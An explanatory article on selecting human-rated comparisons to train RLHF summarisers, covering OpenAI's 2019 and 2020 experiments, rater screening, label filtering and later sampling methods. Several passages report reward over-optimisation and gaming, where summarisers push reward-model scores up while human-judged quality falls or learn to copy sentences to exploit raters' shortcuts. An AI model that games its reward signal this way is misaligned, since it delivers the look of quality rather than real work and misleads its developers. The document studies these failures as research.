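# Selecting human-rated outputs to train summarisers with reinforcement learning from human feedback

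## How a summariser is trained on human comparisons and where selection enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. It suits tasks in which people can recognise good work more easily than they can define it. Summarising is a standard example. A summary should be short and accurate and keep what matters most in the original, but nobody has a formula for what matters most. A developer shows people two summaries of the same text and asks which is better, trains a second model to predict their answers, and then trains the first model to write summaries that the second model scores highly.

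The summariser is the model that writes the summaries (technical papers call it the policy). A comparison is a source text with two summaries, and a rater is the person who picks the better summary. The reward model is a second model that scores summaries to predict which ones raters will pick.

Gleave and Irving (2022) estimate in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that, at five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take one person more than four years of full-time work. A summariser can produce an unlimited number of summaries, so people can judge only a tiny share of them. A selection strategy is any rule for choosing which ones they judge. To be worth using, a strategy has to outperform the random baseline, in which the same number of comparisons is chosen at random.

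### From comparisons to a trained summariser

Most experiments on selection build on the method in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), in which a team at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The team took a language model already trained to predict text and trained it further to imitate the summaries that Reddit users write of their own posts. The resulting model was the starting point for three steps, which the team repeated several times.

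The first step is to collect comparisons. For each post, the team gathered summaries from the current summariser, the starting model and other sources, along with the "reference" summary by the post's own author, and sent pairs of them to raters in large batches. A rater first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without having seen the post, which revealed ambiguities. The rater then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, notes that developers often reduce such scales to a binary choice before training. The chapter adds that the chosen answer is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be poor.

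The second step is to fit the reward model. It begins as a copy of the starting model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number r(x, y) for a post x and a summary y. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, the probability that a person prefers summary A to summary B is

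P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to the score of every summary changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero; OpenAI set it by convention at the average reference summary. Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity as small as possible:

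loss = − average of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is near zero when the model scores the chosen summary much higher than the rejected one, and it grows without limit as the model scores the rejected summary further above the chosen one. One careless rating of an obvious pair can therefore affect the model quite strongly.

The third step is to train the summariser. It writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) raises the probability of whatever scored well. With nothing to hold it back, the summariser can drift into gibberish that happens to score highly. Developers prevent this with a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model:

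R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current summariser writes y when given x, π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the size of the charge. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of that logarithm over the summariser's own outputs.) For a given reward model, the best possible summariser under this penalty has an exact form:

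π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. So the ideal result of training is the starting model with each summary's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β).

OpenAI used β = 0.05 in its main runs. At that setting, a 0.1 lead in score multiplies one summary's odds relative to another by e², or about 7.4. PPO only approaches this ideal, but the formula shows why the choice of comparisons matters so much. The same exponential applies to the reward model's errors, so a summary overrated by 0.1 gains as much as one that deserves the extra 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to train the summariser directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but someone still has to choose those comparisons.

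### Where someone has to choose

Choices enter at four points: the posts and summaries, the pairing of summaries, the raters, and the ratings that go into training.

OpenAI started from about 3 million Reddit posts. Users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and the team used these as its reference summaries. It removed duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader could follow, dropped posts on subjects such as suicide, and required a reference summary of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That left 123,169 posts. More than half came from one forum, r/relationships, and about two thirds dealt with relationships. Stiennon and colleagues admit that they "didn't have a systematic plan for which policies to sample from", meaning which models would write the summaries. Lambert describes a firmer rule in current practice,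 which is to collect ratings on outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one.

Pairing matters because some pairs are much harder to judge than others. When OpenAI's researchers compared two fairly random samples from a single RLHF-trained summariser, they agreed with one another about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a sample from the starting model with a reference summary. Whoever chooses the pairs therefore affects how noisy the data will be, perhaps without meaning to. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a replication of OpenAI's work, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) counted 47 different pairings of sources in the training data and 241 in the validation data, so a reward model is tested on many kinds of pair that were absent from its training.

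OpenAI hired its raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms. Candidates did a paid trial, and the team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, then dismissed the weakest performers as the project went on. On one subset of comparisons, the raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Choosing raters this way is also a selection strategy, and it fits the reward model to the preferences of people who judge summaries as OpenAI's researchers do.

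The last choice is filtering, which means discarding ratings after they have been collected. OpenAI filtered the validation data it used to choose among reward models, keeping only ratings confident enough that it expected them to agree with its researchers 80% of the time. It kept nearly all of the training data, because filtering generally made the reward model less accurate. Commercial buyers of ratings filter more freely, and Lambert expects them to discard a larger share of the early batches in a contract than of the later ones. Filtering can improve the data, but only choices made before rating can save on wages, because by the time ratings are filtered the raters have already done the work.

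### The TL;DR comparisons

OpenAI released its ratings in 2020. Later researchers have tested most of their selection strategies on these TL;DR comparisons. They usually treat the released data as a pool, hiding the ratings, revealing only those that a strategy selects, and training a reward model on them. According to OpenAI's guide to the release, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), each row contains a post, two summaries, the name of the model that wrote each summary, an anonymous code for the rater, and the rater's choice, often with a confidence level.

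OpenAI's paper reports 64,832 comparisons in the dataset, but Gleave and Irving, Huang and colleagues, and *Less is More* (2025), a study of data selection, all use a released training split of 92,858. The difference probably has two causes. First, each row records one rater's choice, so a comparison that many people judged fills many rows. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, print two examples from the dataset with 22 votes each. Second, the release includes data beyond what the paper used. OpenAI says the training data for the paper's model is in batches 3 to 10 and the later batches are mainly evaluation data. For example, the released training split includes 5,614 rows that compare two samples from the larger version of the starting model, a pairing that is not in the paper's list of training data. It is uncertain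 how many of the 28,026 extra rows are repeat votes and how many come from later batches.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) counts only 14,767 distinct posts among the 92,858 rows, a little over six rows per post. For its experiments, it kept one comparison per post, which cut the training set to 14,764. Two studies that both report training on the TL;DR comparisons can therefore differ sixfold in how much data they used.

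### Two kinds of doubt

A reward model's prediction of which summary people will choose can be uncertain for two reasons. Gleave and Irving use the standard terms, "epistemic" and "aleatoric" uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty, or reducible uncertainty, comes from a lack of knowledge and would decrease with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty, or irreducible noise, comes from randomness in the ratings.

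For reducible uncertainty, imagine a reward model that has never met a summary with the people in the story swapped round, so that the one who cheated becomes the one who was betrayed. It might give the correct summary and the swapped one the same score. Nearly every rater would pick the correct one, so a modest number of such comparisons should clear up the doubt. (OpenAI's finished reward models preferred the original summary to a role-swapped version in 92.9% of cases for the smaller model and 97.2% for the larger.)

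One of Gooding and Mansoor's examples illustrates irreducible noise, disagreement that another rater would not settle. A Reddit user planning a road trip across the United States asks whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones. Both summaries contain that question in slightly different words, and the raters split 11 to 11.

In both cases the reward model may predict 50%, so the prediction alone is not enough to tell which kind of doubt is present. A strategy that sends raters the comparisons with predictions closest to 50% will therefore collect many where the doubt comes from noise, which more data cannot reduce. Gleave and Irving suspected that this happens with the TL;DR comparisons, where the noise varies widely between comparisons and is often large enough to mask the reducible doubt.

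### How much one rating is worth

A small calculation shows how much comparisons can differ in value. Suppose that the quality of a summary depends on one measurable feature, and that its reward is a weight w times that feature. The true weight is 1, but the developer does not know this and wants to estimate it from ratings. Let d be the gap between the two summaries on the feature. Under the Bradley–Terry model a rater picks the summary with more of the feature with probability p = σ(wd), which is σ(d) at the true weight. The standard measure of how much one rating reveals about w is its Fisher information:

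information = d² × p(1 − p)

A larger gap makes the choice depend more strongly on w, which is reflected in the d² factor, but it also makes the choice more predictable, so p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. The last column of the table takes the standard error of an estimate to be roughly one over the square root of the total information.

| Gap d | Chance p that the better summary wins | Information per rating | Ratings needed to estimate w to within about ±0.1 (one standard error) |
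|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.0025 | about 40,000 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 | about 230 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.09 | about 1,100 |

A rating gives the most information about w when the gap is about 2.4. One such rating gives as much information as roughly 176 ratings of the near-tie or five of the pair with an obvious winner. Near-ties give the least because the raters' answers are almost random whatever the value of w. Ratings of the pair with an obvious winner add little because the developer could have guessed the answer.

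At the peak, about 92% of raters favour the same summary, so two raters chosen at random would agree about 85% of the time. Raters in OpenAI's training data agreed 72% of the time. This suggests that the summaries in a typical comparison there were more evenly matched than is ideal, though agreement may have varied widely between comparisons.

All of this rests on strong assumptions. Real summaries differ in many features at once, and a rating gives information only about the mix of features on which its two summaries differ. The value of a rating therefore depends on what the developer has already collected, and a tenth comparison of the same sort adds less information than a first comparison of a new sort. The best gap also depends on the weight w that the developer is trying to find. If w were 0.5, the best gap would be about 4.8.

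The calculation also assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, which gives them only a 1 in 400 chance of picking the worse summary at a gap of 6. A tired person probably slips more often. The model may also be inaccurate when the gap is small. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two chatbots. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores implied, perhaps because people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. They present the idea that the same holds for reward models only as a hypothesis. Even if it does, a multiplier of 1.37 would raise the value of the near-tie in the table from 0.0025 to just under 0.005, which is still tiny.

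### Measuring whether a strategy worked

Researchers compare strategies on four main yardsticks, and a strategy can look good on one and do nothing on another.

Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the summary that the rater chose. It is easy to compute and interpret, but its range is narrow because raters disagree. Where 83% of people favour one summary, even a perfect reward model matches only 83% of individual ratings. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so a selection strategy as good as doubling the comparisons would also raise it by only about one point, which variation between training runs could easily hide.

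The more serious gap is that the reward model's accuracy is measured on the summaries in the test set, whereas training pushes the summariser towards summaries of a new kind. OpenAI trained several summarisers against an early reward model, using different KL penalties. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better, but further optimisation lowered their quality while the predicted scores stayed high. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

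Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice people made. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) uses it to evaluate its strategy. A model that always answers 50% gets −0.69, and a perfect model on noiseless data would get 0. Unlike accuracy, log-likelihood distinguishes a model that gives the preferred summary a probability of 55% from one that gives it 90%, so it can improve when the model's probabilities become better calibrated, even if its ranking of summaries stays the same. Like accuracy, it doesn't measure how the model performs on summaries outside the test set.

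ROUGE is an older automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. It needs no raters, but it penalises a good summary that uses different words, and it treats the reference as the ideal even when people prefer the model's version. In OpenAI's tests, ROUGE matched raters' preferences about 57% of the time on samples from the starting models and about 50%, the level expected by chance, on samples from the RLHF-trained summariser.

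The human win rate, the share of posts on which people prefer the trained summariser's summary to the reference, comes closest to measuring what a developer wants. OpenAI's RLHF summariser with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate reference summaries. Part of the RLHF summarisers' success came from writing longer summaries, which raters tended to prefer, and correcting for length lowered their win rate by about five percentage points. The win rate also reflects every step of training, so a poor result may come from the reinforcement learning and have little to do with the comparisons.

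Because human judges are expensive, many later studies use another language model as the judge. Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* reports one set of results in which the same training method has a win rate of 70.1% with Anthropic's Claude 5.5 Haiku as judge and 66.9% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Win rates from different judges are therefore not directly comparable.

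## OpenAI's 2019 experiment: rating summaries from the original model or the current one

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared having people rate summaries from the original model, which stays the same, with having them rate summaries from the current summariser, which changes as it trains. An overlapping team at OpenAI released the TL;DR comparisons a year later.

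The summariser was a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the main runs it had no prior training on reference summaries. The team simply added "TL;DR:" to the end of a text and let the model continue for up to 75 tokens. The texts were Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Raters hired through the company Scale AI saw four summaries of each text and picked the best, which spread the cost of reading the text over more summaries. The reward model used the Bradley–Terry formula extended to four options:

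P(summary b is best) = exp(r(x, y_b)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) + exp(r(x, y₃)) + exp(r(x, y₄))]

The largest runs used 60,000 of these four-way ratings. The team also trained GPT-2 on two simpler tasks, continuing a book passage in a happy style or a vividly descriptive one.

### Offline and online collection

In offline collection, every summary comes from the original model, and raters finish their work before reinforcement learning begins. In online collection, raters start with the original model's summaries and then judge the current summariser's output while it trains. The team set a schedule for how many ratings it needed before the summariser wrote its n-th practice summary, out of 2 million:

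l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × [1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²]

Here N₀ is the number of ratings at the start and N is the final total. Three quarters of the remaining N − N₀ ratings had to arrive by the halfway point of training. If raters fell behind, training paused. The team refitted the reward model 19 times during training, each time starting again from GPT-2 and using all the ratings collected so far.

Online collection is a remedy for distribution shift, which occurs when reinforcement learning pushes the summariser towards kinds of summary missing from the reward model's training data.

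Training can push the model very strongly towards summaries with high rewards. The team scaled rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's output, and set β to 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. By the formula for the ideal summariser, a reward one standard deviation higher would multiply a summary's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for news and by about 3 × 10¹⁴ for Reddit posts. PPO stops far short of this. Sixty thousand four-way ratings cover 240,000 summaries, so a type of summary that the original model writes once in a million attempts would probably be missing from offline data, even if training later made it common. With online collection, raters see such summaries as the model starts to produce them.

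### How much online collection helped

The team compared its models on 1,024 texts from each dataset, with three raters judging each pair of summaries. The table gives the share of texts on which most raters preferred the online model trained on 60,000 ratings.

| Compared with | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Offline model, 60,000 ratings | 64% | 65% |
| Online model, 30,000 ratings | 40% | 62% |
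| Online model, 15,000 ratings | 79% | 47% |
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Reference summaries | 96% | 84% |

Ziegler and colleagues give the online model's win rate over the offline one on TL;DR as 71% in their introduction but 64% in their results table. They don't explain the difference, which is too big for rounding, and the standard error on 1,024 posts is only about 1.5 percentage points. The 64% is the safer figure because they report its sample size and method. The 71% may be a mistake, since they also give 71% as the rate at which the model copied whole sentences from Reddit posts.

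Variation between training runs is a bigger worry. The model trained on 30,000 ratings beat the one trained on 60,000 on 60% of TL;DR posts. There is no obvious reason why extra ratings would make a summariser worse, so chance differences in training can probably produce a 60–40 result alone, and online collection's 64–36 win is only slightly larger. Online collection won by a similar margin on both datasets, which is some evidence that its advantage is real, but the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

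The ROUGE scores are also weak evidence on which method is better. Online collection scored about 3 points higher on news (28.7 against 25.6, averaged over three versions of ROUGE) and almost the same on TL;DR (11.2 against 11.1). Ziegler and colleagues found it expensive to repeat runs with human raters, and they warn that the gap on news may be "largely noise". The online news model trained on only 15,000 ratings scored 29.6, higher than the one trained on 60,000, which supports their warning.

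Online training showed no sign of an advantage on the style tasks. With 5,000 ratings each, the online model beat the offline model 50% of the time on happy continuations and 52% on descriptive ones. Offline models trained on 5,000 ratings did about as well as those trained on 20,000. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that such tasks need very little data because language models can learn to recognise sentiment from a few examples. If so, the reward model could learn most of what it needed from the original model's outputs, and outputs from the current model added little.

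### Fresh summaries did not prevent copying

The online model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on news. It was at least somewhat selective about what it copied. On TL;DR it began by copying the post's first three words 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% when the post opened with a filler word such as "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the reward model may not have caused this selectivity.

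Raters preferred the copied summaries to the reference summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They slightly preferred an even cruder method, taking the first three sentences of the text, to the copied summaries. The researchers disagreed, writing in OpenAI's blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that they found the reference summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

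This is partly because copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers told raters to mark down summaries that included information missing from the text, but didn't mention copying. When they checked 30 summaries by each model on each dataset, 26 of the copying model's summaries were accurate on TL;DR and 29 on news, compared with 6 on each for the original GPT-2. A model trained only to imitate reference summaries was accurate on 8 and 19, and its errors often came from swapping names or merging sentences wrongly.

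Accuracy alone can't explain the raters' preference for copied text if the reference summaries were accurate too. The researchers suspected that raters were using copying as a quick test. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source takes far less time than working out whether a paraphrase is faithful, and raters wanted to work fast. OpenAI describes the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it." This explanation is an inference from the raters' choices, but it fits their preference for both kinds of copied text over the references.

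Online collection could not fix the copying, because it only helps when the reward model is wrong about which summary raters would choose. Here the reward model correctly predicted that raters would choose copies, and each new round of ratings confirmed it. The evaluation had the same weakness because the judges came from the same group of raters, which Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous". This overlap also makes the 64% win over offline collection harder to interpret, since raters may have preferred the online model partly because it copied more.

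The starting model made a large difference. When the team trained GPT-2 to imitate reference summaries before applying the same online training, the resulting model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on TL;DR and 30% on news. It had higher ROUGE scores than the copying model, but raters preferred the copying model on 80% of TL;DR posts and 74% of news articles. The more original summaries were often wrong, with only 11 of 30 accurate on TL;DR and 20 of 30 on news.

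### Quality control and the case for large batches

The raters often disagreed with the researchers about which summary was best. In the body of their paper, Ziegler and colleagues say they agreed with raters 46% of the time on TL;DR, where random choices among four summaries would agree 25% of the time. But their appendix says that raters agreed with each other 46% of the time and with researchers only 38% of the time. The figures for the sentiment task show the same mismatch, so the numbers in the main text probably came from the wrong row. Researchers agreed with one another 61% of the time. All of these checks used summaries from the original model, so they don't measure agreement about the copied summaries that came later.

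Online collection made poor ratings harder to catch. Ratings typically had to come back within about 30 minutes. To monitor its freelancers, Scale mixed in test questions on which several trusted raters had already agreed. These used the original model's summaries, so they became easier to spot as the summariser changed. By the time Scale identified a weak rater, some of that person's ratings might already have trained the reward model, and the team often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished. The software was also fragile, because rating, reward modelling and reinforcement learning ran at the same time and a bug in one could ruin the whole run.

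The offline ratings suffered from much of this too. The team had expected online collection to be crucial, so it imposed the same fast turnaround on the offline experiments. The comparison therefore shows what fresh summaries add when all the ratings are rushed. A developer is more likely to face a choice between rushed ratings of fresh summaries and careful ratings of old ones, which the experiment didn't test.

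Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality probably limited their results, and that online collection had made the data worse. As a compromise, they recommended alternating between rating and training in large batches, with each new batch drawn from the latest summariser. Developers can then take the time to check each batch properly, while the ratings still keep up with the summariser as it changes. They also have time to choose which comparisons to send to raters, such as those the reward model is unsure about. Stiennon and colleagues switched to batches the following year, but they also trained raters more closely and used larger models, so their better results can't be attributed to batching alone.

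### Later work on which outputs to rate

Later researchers have also used "online" to mean training a model on its own fresh output, whether or not people rate that output. Both arms of the 2019 experiment would count as online in this sense. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that online training beat offline training on four tasks when both moved the model equally far from its starting point. The gap on OpenAI's summarisation data was among the largest. But their online method used no new human ratings. They fitted a preference model to the existing comparisons and used it to label fresh summaries, while the offline method trained directly on the old comparisons. The result therefore supports training on fresh summaries but gives little evidence about whether people need to rate them.

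Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) come closer to the 2019 question in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model with offline, batched and online ratings, using batches of 25,600. Batched and online collection both did much better than offline. Their best method, which also chose pairs by the reward model's uncertainty, needed fewer than 20,000 ratings to match offline training on 200,000. The prompts included some summarisation tasks, but the paper gives no separate result for them. The rater was a simulation built on a larger model, so it answered at once and never took shortcuts. The experiment therefore did not test the problem that turned OpenAI against online collection.

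There is also a theoretical case for rating outputs from the current model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of ratings needed to reduce the error to ε grows like 1/ε² when all outputs come from the starting model, but only like ln(1/ε) when they come from the current model and batches are large enough. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 would then take 100 times as many ratings with the starting model's outputs, but only about twice as many with the current model's. The proof assumes that raters' choices follow the true reward, which they did not in the 2019 experiment.

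Repeatedly sampling from the current model can also make it oscillate or collapse onto a few outputs if updates are too aggressive, as Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. The risk depends partly on whether the developer also keeps replacing the reference model that anchors the training. OpenAI's 2019 team kept the original GPT-2 as the reference model throughout.

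Even with fresh outputs, someone has to decide which pairs to draw. The usual practice is to sample both at random from the current model. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, do this for only half of the pairs. For the other half, they take one output from an exaggerated version of the current model and one from a version pulled back towards the starting model. If h stands for the scores the current model gives to each possible next token, and h₀ for the starting model's scores, the two versions use:

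exaggerated: (1 + β)h − βh₀

pulled back: (1 − β)h + βh₀

To raise the true reward, training should respond to errors in the predicted difference between two outputs' rewards. The usual loss responds to errors in the predicted probability that one output is preferred. When one output has a large lead, the Bradley–Terry curve flattens, so the same error in the reward difference produces a smaller error in the probability. PILAF compensates by drawing more pairs with a large predicted lead. In its idealised form, it makes a pair with a predicted lead of 3 about 5.5 times as common, relative to an even pair, as random sampling would. Feng and colleagues prove that training on these comparisons moves the model, to a first approximation, in the direction that most improves the true objective.

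In the main test, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training, and so with fewer ratings. It ended with an average reward of −9.80, against −10.16 for random sampling, and stayed closer to the starting model (a KL divergence of 25.0 against 35.2). Generating a pair took 1.5 times as much computation on average. The test used dialogue, not summaries, and the rater was a reward model that followed the Bradley–Terry formula by design. PILAF's choice of pairs may not bring the same benefit with human raters.

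Another option is to collect more feedback only when the reward model begins to fail. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained models to write short stories and plans for research experiments. They trained against a cheap reward model, regularly had an expert score about 100 outputs, and stopped when the expert's scores fell significantly. They then collected more expert feedback and used it to rewrite the reward model's instructions. The expert was a stronger language model standing in for a person, and neither task involved summaries.

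On stories, this version recovered up to 35% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, with about 50 times fewer expert judgements. Most of the gain came by the first refresh. On research plans, it did no better than training against the original reward model and stopping in time. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback at fixed intervals worked much better, recovering about 80% of the improvement on stories with up to 20 times fewer judgements, and all of it on research plans with 10 times fewer.

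The type of feedback the expert gave mattered as well as its timing. When Ye and Benton retrained the story reward model on the expert's scores alone, the story-writing model was exploiting it again within 200 training steps of each refresh. Reward models trained on the expert's written reasoning resisted exploitation for far longer. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had made a similar proposal for summaries, suggesting that raters describe what was wrong with a summary instead of ranking it against others. They argued that two people may disagree about which fault is worst but still agree that each has found a real one.

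## OpenAI's 2020 experiment: dropping unsure labels and less reliable raters

Rushed, unreliable ratings had limited the quality of OpenAI's 2019 summarisers. For the next attempt, Stiennon and colleagues put much more work into choosing and training raters. They also tested whether discarding the weakest ratings would improve the reward model, but this generally made it less accurate. Several studies from 2025 and 2026, however, report large gains from discarding most of a dataset, and one of them used the same TL;DR comparisons.

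### How OpenAI screened its raters

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters, discussed the cases where they disagreed, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed the qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style.

New raters all judged the same comparisons in their paid trial. For some of these, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why.

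The team kept checking raters' work after the trial. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the team measure how often raters agreed. Researchers answered raters' questions in a chat room and went over disagreements on video calls. They worried that raters' standards might drift over the months, so they included some comparisons between the starting model and the reference summaries in most batches. The starting model won about the same share of these comparisons throughout.

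Raters use the nine-point confidence scale differently, so the team calculated a separate cut-off for each one, above which it expected that rater to agree with the researchers 80% of the time.

Across the training data, raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. When researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement with each other rose to about 95%. So much of the disagreement probably came from one person missing details, although some researchers may have deferred to a colleague.

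### Which summaries the raters compared

OpenAI had no systematic plan for choosing summaries, but its selection became more varied as the team added new batches to the earlier ones. The team trained the first reward model on 10,790 comparisons, all involving one early model trained to imitate reference summaries, and the last on about 64,700 comparisons covering 46 different pairings of summary sources.

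About 44% of those comparisons paired a model's summary with the reference summary, 27% paired two samples from the same imitation-trained model, and 13% paired two samples from the same RLHF-trained summariser.

An earlier reward model had helped to produce at least one of the summaries in 37% of the comparisons. The team had used it either to train the summariser or for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N summaries (here between 8 and 512) and the one that the reward model scores highest is selected. With both methods, raters see summaries that the reward model scores highly, which is a good way to find the ones it overrates.

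### Dropping ratings did not help

OpenAI tried two filters on the training data. One removed ratings below each rater's confidence cut-off. Low-confidence ratings were less useful than high-confidence ones, but the reward model was still more accurate with them than without. The other removed all ratings by people who agreed less often with the researchers, and this did not help either.

The evidence is thin. OpenAI gives no table of results, so the size of the effect is unknown. A reward model's accuracy also depended on its random starting values and the order of the training data, so the team trained between 3 and 10 versions of each model and kept the best. OpenAI does not say whether it did this for the filtering tests. The worst raters had also already failed the trial or lost their jobs, so the second filter could only remove people who had passed several checks.

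A simple model shows why that might matter. Suppose one summary in each comparison is better, and each rater picks it with probability p, making mistakes at random. Two raters then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

OpenAI's raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies that the chance p of a rating being correct was about 0.83. A rating's signal can be defined as 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for a coin toss and 0.66 on average here. If a model in effect averages over N ratings with average signal s, its ability to separate signal from noise depends on N × s². Dropping a weak rating raises s but lowers N. By this measure, keeping a rating helps whenever its signal is more than half the average.

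The threshold is a signal of 0.33, which means a rater picks the better summary about two times in three. If the researchers are right 83% of the time, such a rater would agree with them about 61% of the time. OpenAI's weakest raters agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time even on the hardest comparisons, so by this estimate none of them was unreliable enough to be worth dropping.

The estimate depends on mistakes being random. If raters consistently favour copied sentences, as OpenAI's did in 2019, collecting more of their ratings only reinforces the mistake. Filtering could help, but only if it detects this bias, and dropping unsure labels may miss it because raters can be very confident in biased ratings.

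OpenAI's result also applies only to ratings that a developer has already paid for. Since confident ratings were more useful than unsure ones, spending the same money on more of the confident kind might still have helped. (The test probably flattered confident ratings, since OpenAI chose its reward models using validation data that it had filtered for confidence.)

### One rating each, or three?

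OpenAI could also have improved its data by having several people judge each comparison. On comparisons with enough shared ratings, taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The team usually collected only one rating per comparison so that it could cover more of them.

Stiennon and colleagues found that reward model accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each doubling of the training data. They trained models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. If the number of ratings is fixed, collecting three for each comparison cuts the number of comparisons to a third, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.6, halvings. This would lower accuracy by roughly 1.7 points.

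The cleaner ratings would win some of this back. OpenAI did not measure how much, but the simple model above gives an estimate. The majority of three raters is right with probability

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.92

This predicts 78% agreement with researchers, close to the 77% that OpenAI measured. Taking the majority choice raises the signal from 0.66 to 0.85. The value of a rating depends on the square of its signal, so one majority choice is worth about 1.6 single ratings but requires three. Using majority choices would therefore lose about 1 point of accuracy overall, so OpenAI was probably right to collect one rating per comparison.

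A developer could save money by asking for a third rating only when the first two disagree. That takes 2.28 ratings per comparison on average, which is still more than 1.6.

The estimate ignores biases that raters share, which will often lead a majority of three to choose the wrong summary. The comparisons with several ratings may not have been typical, and the 1.1-point figure comes from data with mostly single ratings, so it may not hold for cleaner data. Some comparisons also deserve more care than others, and a developer who knew which ones could use the extra ratings on those. Finally, the estimate covers accuracy on held-out comparisons, not the quality of the summaries that the trained summariser writes.

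### Where accuracy stops being a guide

OpenAI's over-optimisation experiment is the clearest sign of that gap. The team trained summarisers against the third of its four generations of reward model, which had been trained on about 47,000 comparisons, using progressively weaker KL penalties. With β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, the summarisers ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 from the starting model, and the most extreme summariser reached 250. At a divergence of 19, a typical summary from the trained summariser was e¹⁹, or about 180 million, times as probable as it was under the starting model.

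Quality first rose and then fell, and by the end the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people disliked. Quality also rose and then fell when the team used best-of-N sampling to pick the summaries with the highest ROUGE scores, but it peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

Filtering may discard the comparisons that help prevent over-optimisation. OpenAI had raters judge 8,293 pairs of summaries from two of its more heavily optimised summarisers, with both summaries in each pair coming from the same model. These ratings gave the final reward model training data on the kind of summary that optimisation produces. Comparisons of this sort were also the hardest to judge, so a filter based on raters' confidence or agreement would probably remove many of them first. The reward model might then become easier to exploit even as its accuracy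 on an ordinary test set rose. OpenAI did not report whether its filtered reward models led to worse summaries.

### Later rules that discard most of the data

The later studies mostly use direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method by Rafailov and colleagues that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For each comparison it minimises

loss = −log σ(βm), where m = log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

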